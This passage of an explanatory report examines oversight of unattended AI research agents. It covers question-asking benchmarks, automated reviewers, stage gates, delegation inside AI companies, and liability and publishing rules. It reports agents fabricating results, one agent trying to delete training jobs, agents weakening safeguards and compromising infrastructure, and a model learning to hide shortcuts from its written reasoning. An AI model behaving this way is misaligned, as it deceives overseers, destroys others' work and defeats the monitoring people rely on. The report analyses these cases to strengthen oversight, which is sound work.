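In the question about the training programme, "earnings" could mean hourly or yearly pay, and a good research assistant would ask which. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested whether data-science agents ask, using tasks that left out something the agent needed to know. When told to ask sparingly, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of the tasks with an unclear measure of success, and GPT-5.4 never asked. The agents usually picked an interpretation and carried on without mentioning the problem. When encouraged to ask freely, they caught most of the unclear tasks but also asked many needless questions about clear ones.

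*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores this trade-off with two quantities. Precision P is the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, and recall R is the share of the missing information that its questions address. The overall score is:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find five missing facts has 100% recall but only 10% precision, so it scores 0.18. No model tested was consistently good at recall and precision together. Both benchmarks date from spring 2026, and newer models may have improved.

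Timing matters as much as judgment in an overnight run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent looks for unresolved choices as soon as it has read a plan it will carry out, and asks about them before starting work that depends on the answers. The economist would then get the question about earnings before going to bed. The agent still wouldn't ask about the bad join, because it hasn't noticed it, and probably wouldn't ask about the favourable model, because its persona includes an instruction to trust its own judgment.

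### An automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can block the deletion at any hour without waking anyone. Its error rate depends on the test. Claude Code's auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the same article, Anthropic cautioned against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

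An automated reviewer with these figures is a useful second barrier, but a read-only login would protect the other teams' records more reliably. The figures also cover only dangerous actions, so they don't apply to the bad join or the favourable model.

A separate AI reviewer could check the analysis itself, but its results depend on how it is set up. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that an AI auditor flagged scientific code at substantially different rates depending on how the task described the code's purpose. Anyone who relies on such a reviewer should therefore measure its errors with the instructions it will be given in practice.

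### Inspection of logs and results

By morning it is too late to prevent the deletion, though a backup could reverse it. The economist can still catch both analytical mistakes before they reach a reader, but will need more than the agent's written report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI auditor on work by automated research systems. The auditor looked for four problems, including choosing which results to report after seeing them all. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives its accuracy as 53.7% from the paper alone, which is little better than guessing, and 81.5% with the logs and code. Even with those records, the auditor was wrong almost one time in five.

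Other checks of papers against their records found many mismatches. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports fabricated results in 25.6% of papers by Claude Code, 41.0% by Codex and 82.1% by Kimi Code. "Fabricated" here includes invented numbers, settings that differ from the code, and references with incorrect details. For *FARS* (2026), human reviewers compared each paper's claims with its code, logs and raw outputs. They mentioned fabricated experimental results 21 times and judged 16 of these to be breaches of research integrity.

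A program can do part of this work by comparing every number in a draft with the recorded measurements. *AutoResearchClaw* reports that when such a check was removed, the number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from three to five out of ten. Three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced, but a reader without the records would have thought the system had improved.

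For the economist, the most useful record is the list of all 100 estimates. If 70 are near zero and the report features one of the largest, the problem is obvious, and the m-value described earlier could quantify it. The bad join is harder to find, because someone has to look at the code or notice that the joined table has more workers than the original. In user tests for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some people overlooked the step where an error began because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself later. Checking the number of workers after each join would be more reliable than counting on someone to spot the error in the log.

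### Stage gates and the human-gates study

A stage gate is a fixed point in a project where work stops until a person decides how to proceed. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests three such gates in HLER, a pipeline for social science. A language model proposes research questions, criticises the study design, interprets the results and drafts the paper. Fixed statistical code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. At the gates, a person chooses the research question, approves the method before seeing the final estimates, and decides whether to publish.

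The comparison version used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for the roles both versions shared. It had no human gates, and the model wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data. Each version ran 25 times on each of three modern health datasets and one set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three expert reviewers judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results.

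| Outcome | HLER | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The method could support a causal claim | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| At least one critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The headline result is that critical failures fell from 72% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at the last gate refused to publish because of a flaw, since the gate had contained the problem. This is why the critical failure rate could be 16% even though 35% of HLER runs failed on the causal method alone.

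That rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of circulation. But a gatekeeper who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero, and the comparison version had nobody who could refuse a paper. If refused papers count as flawed work, at least 35% of HLER runs failed, so HLER at best halved the failure rate. The reviewers weren't told which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a person's refusal would have revealed it.

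#### How much the gates contributed

The difference can't be credited entirely to the human gates, because the comparison version also lacked the fixed statistical code. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more analyses on two of the datasets. The table shows how many had at least one critical failure.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statistical code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
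| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

When the rows are combined, 13 of 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. Chance could fairly easily explain that difference. The counting rule also favours the gates, because only a run with a gate can end in a refusal. Fixed code made a larger difference, with 11 failures in 40 runs compared with 23 in 40 without it. Both changes probably helped, but the fixed code may well have helped more than the gates.

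It isn't obvious how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, errors in handling data or running code were the main problem in only one failed run of each version. The biggest differences were in invented references and facts, which were the main problem in 3 HLER runs and 21 comparison runs, and in text that misrepresented the results, which was the main problem in 3 HLER runs and 18 comparison runs. Fixed code could make it easier for the model to report the right numbers, but it is hard to see how it would prevent an invented reference.

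One case shows code and people working together. An agent tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard test showed that they were not. Early drafts understated the problem. Later rounds of AI review gave it more weight, and the person responsible for final approval refused to publish.

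Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at each gate or whether different people would have made the same decisions. So the results can't show how well gates would work if the gatekeeper were hurried or shared the persona's beliefs.

#### Where to put the gates

The tests of scripted guidance in *AutoResearchClaw* suggest that gates are useful both early and late. Guidance only before the experiments produced three papers good enough for acceptance, as did guidance only afterwards. Guidance at three points spread across the project produced five, two fewer than the six-point schedule described earlier. Early guidance made designs practical, for example by cutting one experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Late guidance kept the claims within the evidence but couldn't supply results the experiments had failed to produce.

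Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide their attention. Let λ be the share that goes to the gate at one stage, with the rest going to general supervision. Let n be the number of candidate outputs the agent produces at that stage, and χ a measure of how similar they are in quality. Let ψ_A and ψ_Z be the productivity of attention at the gate and in general supervision. The best share is:

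λ = ln(χ n ψ_A / ψ_Z) / ψ_A

With χ = 2 and both productivities equal to 4, the gate should get 17% of the researcher's attention if the agent produces one candidate and 75% if it produces ten. The experiment didn't test this increase because it didn't vary the number of candidates. The increase also follows largely from an assumption that each extra candidate makes the work harder to coordinate. Still, it supports putting a gate where an agent chooses one result from 100.

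The economist could borrow most of this design. Fixed code for preparing the data would remove the agent's reason to touch the shared tables, and if its author wrote the join correctly, no worker would be counted twice. Choosing the main model before seeing any estimates would leave the persona much less room to influence the result. The work could still run overnight, with one gate in the evening and another before publication.

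### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is that human oversight should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People might approve some actions beforehand, monitor others, and review the rest in batches or with help from AI. An agent can need fewer approvals as it proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

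Matching approval to risk is a sensible use of limited attention, because a person would review a deletion while thousands of harmless queries went through without review. Relaxing approval because of a good record is more doubtful, since that record depends on the agent's configuration as much as on the agent itself.

Suppose the economist's agent has worked for 200 nights with neutral instructions and read-only access, and nothing has gone wrong. This is good evidence about the next night under the same conditions. It is very weak evidence about what the agent would do with permission to delete records, because it has never had that permission. It is also weak evidence about what the agent would find under a persona, since personas changed the results so much in the experiments described earlier. Even a new dataset can change how often an agent fails. Without gates or fixed code, the model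 in the human-gates study failed in 64% of runs on two of the modern health datasets and in 88% on the Qing-dynasty registers.

A clean record can also be too short. 200 nights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1.5% a night, which would mean five or six failures a year. That rate may be acceptable if a failure is a crashed query, but not if it is the loss of another team's data.

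The record must also come from real checks. *AutoResearchClaw* can learn when to pause for the researcher. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and continues without pausing where approval is consistently high. This works well if the researcher reads what they approve, but if they have been approving work without reading it, the system will stop pausing at the stages nobody was checking.

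The companion report partly addresses the problem. It recommends reassessing agents when their underlying models change, and warns that an agent in use may drift from the version people tested. A stricter rule would tie each record to the model, instructions, persona, tools, permissions and type of task, and require approval again whenever any of them changed. Applied literally, this rule would prevent most agents from earning much autonomy, because companies release new models every few months and users edit their instructions all the time.

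A more practical rule would be to rerun a fixed set of tasks with planted mistakes after each change, and to bring back approval if the agent does worse or gains access to something new. Permission to delete shared data should require separate evidence, even if the agent has a good record of reading that data. A tested backup would often be easier to provide than that evidence, and it would make the deletion reversible.

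## Research agents inside AI companies

AI companies use research agents to help build and test their own models, and those models then become the agents that work on the next generation. A mistake can therefore spread much further than it would in the economist's study, where joining two tables badly would make one paper wrong. If an agent chooses a bad setting for a training run, the flaw can affect everyone who uses the resulting model, as well as the experiments that the model later runs for the company.

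### How a mistake reaches later models

Agents already help develop their successors. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), people at OpenAI credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the early training of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A mistake can enter the next model through its training data or the rewards that shape its behaviour. A faulty test can also miss a flaw, so that people release a model they would otherwise have held back. Both kinds of mistake can affect later models too, because teams reuse code and tests.

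Suppose people have the same chance, r, of finding and fixing a particular flaw in each generation of models. The flaw will then affect an average of 1/r generations, including the one in which they find it. That is two generations if r is 50% and ten if r is 10%. In practice, r would change over time. User reports could raise it, but it could fall if the company relies on an affected model to test its successor, because a model that has learned to overlook a certain kind of error may well miss it in another model too.

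Anthropic worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of models acting against their developers' intentions could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as The Decoder quotes the company. Anthropic presents this as one possible future. How close it is depends partly on how much research companies have already handed over to AI agents.

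### How much the companies delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did best at monitoring training runs for problems (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

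OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains the basic method. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the tasks were sorted by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It later updated the method for the November figures, so some details may differ.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which can alter the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring and writing code to run models, with the success rates above. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. But in September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would instead tend to hide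 some of the agents' progress.

The other 54% of tasks either failed or needed a person's help. Help was common on longer tasks, with people intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. People therefore still contribute a lot during runs, but the data don't show how often they caught a mistake, since they may also have stepped in to add information. Success here means only that the agent did what the researcher asked, so a classifier would probably count a badly designed experiment as a success if the agent ran it correctly.

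In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so long tasks count for more. If Claude led 10 one-hour tasks and a person led one 30-hour task, Claude would have led 10 of the 11 tasks but only 25% of the work.

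Claude gave some of the ratings behind the 26%, and it may overrate or underrate its own contribution. A constant bias couldn't explain most of the rise since February, but ratings that became more generous as the model changed could explain some of it.

OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development, so the figures don't show which company delegates more. They also don't measure how closely anyone supervised the work.

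Close supervision would be hard because the agents run for so many hours. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent the whole workday reviewing them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Some of that activity probably needs little review, but researchers also have other work. At the busiest point of an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

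### What METR could confirm

METR, an outside non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

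METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main calculation used an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

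METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, so without AI, Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, but it could not run a controlled experiment with and without agents. It also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

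The assessment has important gaps. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's pace estimate also can't confirm the 26%, because models can improve faster for many reasons other than the share of the work Claude leads. The estimate doesn't show whether people checked the agents' work well, either.

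Outsiders can check even less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but the commentator Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on this.

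Still, the outside review was useful, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The gap between that and two is trivial given the uncertainty, but readers of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the factor was below two.

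METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A penalty in the wrong place

A faster pace makes it more important to notice mistakes in training, and some mistakes look like improvements. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a company wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but accidentally penalises what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning while still taking it.

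In a hypothetical case, the model at first takes shortcuts in 400 of every 1,000 tasks and openly discusses 300 of them. With the misplaced penalty, it still takes 400 but discusses only 100. Anyone counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would see a two-thirds drop and think the penalty was working, even though the undiscussed ones had tripled from 100 to 300.

A person or an agent could make this mistake when setting up a training run, and the most obvious check would miss it. To find it, somebody would have to detect shortcuts without relying on what the model writes about them, for example by giving it tasks with known shortcuts and inspecting its answers. If an unattended loop such as autoresearch used the number of openly discussed shortcuts as its metric, it would keep the misplaced penalty as a success and build on it.

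A model trained this way could also make later research harder to oversee. If an agent had learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, its notes would be less useful than those of the agents Fei and colleagues studied, which usually wrote down their own flaws. The reviewer would see less even if the harness, permissions and review process stayed the same.

### Agents that interfered with research systems

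Other failures are much easier to notice. Anthropic has reported that an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 machine units and delete running training jobs. If it had succeeded, other researchers could have lost a lot of work, but they would soon have noticed that their jobs had disappeared. A job that finishes normally with a bad setting is much harder to notice, and its results can go into the next model.

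Limited permissions, backups and approval by the owners of the jobs would all help with such an agent, as they would with the economist's agent, but none of them would reveal a misplaced penalty.

Permission limits could stop an agent from interfering with monitoring, but if it does interfere, the effects may stay hidden. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If nobody had noticed, the company would have been less likely to catch the next problem, including one in a model under development. Research agents shouldn't have permission to edit the systems that monitor them.

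OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued under tighter controls.

In August, OpenAI restricted where Astra could run after early evidence that the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model can therefore leave a company with almost as much research to oversee as before.

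OpenAI has since described stricter limits. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the company trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is fast enough to interrupt most long runs, but someone or something has to notice the problem first and give the order, and in the UK AI Security Institute's test the alert came only after three days.

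### Who reviews agent-led research

The companies mostly describe human review at a few major decisions. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In a smaller example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

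Both arrangements resemble stage gates, and the agent does most of the work between the gates. The engineer can refuse the repair, but will judge it largely from Claude's diagnosis and tests. If Claude misunderstood the cause of the problem, its tests may contain the same mistake.

OpenAI offers some evidence that people still make the high-level decisions. When it sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, high-level planning made up only a tiny share. But the amount of text can't show who made a decision, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could recommend dropping a line of research in one sentence, and a busy researcher could accept it without much thought.

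OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for another gate, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this something to build towards, so it is better read as a goal than as current practice.

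Internal deployment, when staff start using a new model for their own work, may be the most important checkpoint for controlling how one generation of models affects the next. It can happen well before the public release, and a flawed model can then start affecting research on its successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment tests and close monitoring at this stage. A company that saved its most careful tests for the public release would run them after the model had begun to influence the next one.

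These accounts describe which decisions people make, but give much less detail about how. To judge whether the approval steps work, outsiders would need to know who reviews each decision, whether that person sees the logs or only the agent's summary, and how often they refuse. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted mistakes would be even more informative.

### The case for delegation

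The companies have good reasons to delegate despite these risks. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more computing power. Agents are particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, which used to delay researchers. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best coding agents. This suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure the agents' effect on research output.

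Agents could also speed up safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and that such systems could help build defences against other AI. The argument has some force, since safety work would fall further behind if the rest of the field used agents and safety researchers did not. However, the same agents speed up work on more capable models, so delegation improves safety only if safety work keeps up. OpenAI says it can't assume this will happen.

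There is little evidence so far on what agents contribute to safety and alignment work. OpenAI estimates that working time spent on this work rose by 77% between January and September. The company links the rise to new hires, staff moving from other teams and the aftermath of the July incident, so the figure doesn't show what agents contributed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

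### Whether people can still judge the results

Delegating work to agents saves less time than it seems to if people have to check the results carefully. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update old scientific programs. Much of the effort moved from writing code to verifying the results.

An example from mathematics suggests how much checking AI-generated research may need. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer can check, which makes reviewing them much easier. This is rarely possible in AI research, because no program can confirm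 that an experiment addresses the right question.

People at OpenAI still complain about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that frontier agents do poorly on open-ended research, but leaves open whether companies must fix this to automate AI development. If agents remain weak at open-ended research, people will have to keep making the judgments that are hardest to check.

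Agents may be catching up with human researchers at deciding what to do next, though one well-known result exaggerates how far. Anthropic showed its models real research sessions at a difficult point and compared their choice of next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the sessions came from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Because the human choices were already known to be poor, beating them 64% of the time doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general. To test that, Anthropic would need to include sessions in which the researcher chose well.

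Researchers may be losing some of the experience that good judgment depends on, a risk Bainbridge described for plant operators. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI reasonably counts this as time saved, but a researcher who works out why an experiment failed also learns how the system behaves, and colleagues who hear about the failure learn to recognise it. A researcher who has only seen an agent's repairs may find it harder to tell when a surprising result comes from a fault in the training code.

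A company could check whether this is happening by asking researchers to predict the results of some agent-run experiments before reading them. Predictions might also get worse over time because the experiments had become more ambitious. Including some standard experiments in every round would help rule that out.

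## Rules and responsibility for unattended agents

Nobody can sue or fine an agent, so people and organisations have to be responsible for its actions. If someone approved the harmful action, they are the obvious person to hold responsible first. In an unattended run nobody approved it, but at least four parties made earlier choices that allowed the harm: the model's developer, the product maker who set the defaults, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the person who wrote its instructions.

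### A false finding about a medicine

Suppose a health policy institute has an agent that analyses public datasets every night and posts short findings on the institute's website. One night the agent posts a false finding that a common blood pressure drug greatly increases falls among older patients. The dataset uses 99 to mark a missing answer, and the agent read it as 99 falls. Some patients stop taking the drug, and one of them has a stroke.

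A researcher at the institute wrote the agent's instructions, including one to publish once its tests pass. The product has auto-approve on by default, and the institute never changed the setting. The agent mentioned some implausibly high values in its notes and published anyway.

The institute should probably be held responsible first, because it published medical claims under its own name without anyone reading them. A reader who looked at the largest value in the data would have caught the mistake. The researcher is responsible for the careless instruction, but an employer that provides an agent and no reviewer shouldn't be able to shift all the responsibility onto one employee.

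The product maker's share of responsibility depends on what the product lets an agent do without approval by default. Editing files is very different from publishing medical claims, and a product that treats them alike makes this sort of accident more likely. If autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, as Feng and colleagues argue, the maker can't excuse a risky default by pointing out that models have improved. The maker's share would be larger still if an update had turned approval off after the institute set up its agent.

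The developer has the weakest connection to this error because it knew nothing about the dataset. Its connection would be stronger if the model had invented the data or concealed the strange values, because the developer was in the best position to test for those faults. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a model bill on product liability that developers have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The group also says developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to their business customers, so the health institute may already have agreed to bear the cost.

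The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. That is a fair account of who can reduce the risks, but the patient also needs someone to pay compensation. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the law assign liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. It also recommends joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full amount from any responsible party. Suppose a court awards the patient $500,000 and holds the health institute 80% responsible and the developer 20%. If the institute is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $500,000 from the developer, even though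 the developer was only 20% responsible.

All of this depends on whether the patient can find the people responsible. An anonymous operator, like the one behind MJ Rathbun, may be impossible to find even if the law makes them liable.

### American proposals on liability

The SAFE AI Act is the American proposal that deals most directly with agents acting on their own. Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

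An agent that hacked a stranger's computer would clearly fit that description. The false finding is harder to classify, because the agent's instructions told it to publish, so only the error was unintended, and a false claim about a drug isn't obviously an action "against" a patient who later reads it. The answer also depends on whose intentions count. Almost any harmful action is unintended by the developer. But if the test is what the user intended, a developer might escape liability whenever careless instructions had made the harm likely.

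The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research and development. The provision could therefore affect research agents inside AI companies much more than the health institute's agent. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

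As of 4 December, the SAFE AI Act was still a draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a bill that divides responsibility differently. Developers would be liable for defective designs and for failing to warn. An organisation that deploys the system would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The health institute did not obviously do either, since it kept a default and wrote a bad instruction. The patient's claim would therefore be mainly against the developer, which could reply that misreading one code is not a design defect. The bill would at least stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability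 unreasonably.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would hold developers liable without proof of negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. But it covers only catastrophic harms, so it wouldn't help the patient. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A bipartisan group of senators wants to make both developers and users civilly and criminally liable for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

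Most of these proposals focus on the developer. This makes sense for hacking and other behaviour that training could prevent. It works less well for mistakes in research, because an organisation that expects the developer to pay for them has less reason to read what its agents publish.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Europe has a gap in its liability rules for AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for new rules after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. A separate directive on defective products covers software, for products sold after 9 December 2026. It might help the injured patient, but not the drug's manufacturer, which lost only sales.

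Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

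Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little on whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. The testers who approved most of the planted commands had a working "refuse" button, so the ability to intervene was not enough.

Article 14 barely applies to research agents. The high-risk systems it covers are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Analysing data for a paper is not a listed use. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A general coding agent probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because it has many other uses, but it doesn't become high-risk just because a researcher runs it. Article 14 therefore wouldn't cover the health institute's agent. If a hospital built the false finding into software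 that recommends treatments, the Act could cover that software, but not the agent that made the mistake.

The duties on high-risk systems are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The Manchester Compact

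Britain's proposal is broader and at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. The first of its four "guardrails" is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors.

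The first guardrail is the most relevant to unattended runs, but its effect would depend on details that haven't been decided, such as who must be able to step in and how quickly. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain hopes to negotiate the compact, which currently places no obligations on anyone.

### Rules for publishing research

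Journals already hold the human authors responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. It also says that authors who use AI to analyse data should describe this in their methods section. For 2026, the organisers of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, also required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for any resulting falsehoods.

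Disclosure tells readers very little, though, if authors mention only that they used an AI agent. The World Association of Medical Editors went further in 2023, recommending that authors who generate results with AI give the full prompt, the tool and its version, and the time of the query. This is close to the prompt disclosure that Bertran and colleagues want, but it suits a single question to a chatbot better than a night of work by an agent. None of these three sets of rules calls for the complete logs, which a reviewer would need to find the misread 99.

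Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has refused to consider grant applications substantially developed by AI. This rule helps protect the agency from a flood of proposals, but it doesn't govern how funded researchers use agents.

At least one venue has taken the opposite approach to authorship: Agents4Science, an experimental conference in 2025, asked for papers with an AI as the main author and used AI reviewers. This was a useful way to see what agents produce, but an AI author can't answer for a false finding, so somebody else still has to take responsibility.

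Requiring a responsible human author is worthwhile because it establishes who is accountable for the work before anything goes wrong. But an author can sign a paper without reading the logs, just as a user can approve a command without reading it. A journal could reduce this risk by asking for the configuration, the logs and the name of the person who checked the analysis against them. Its rules still wouldn't apply to the health institute, which published on its own website.

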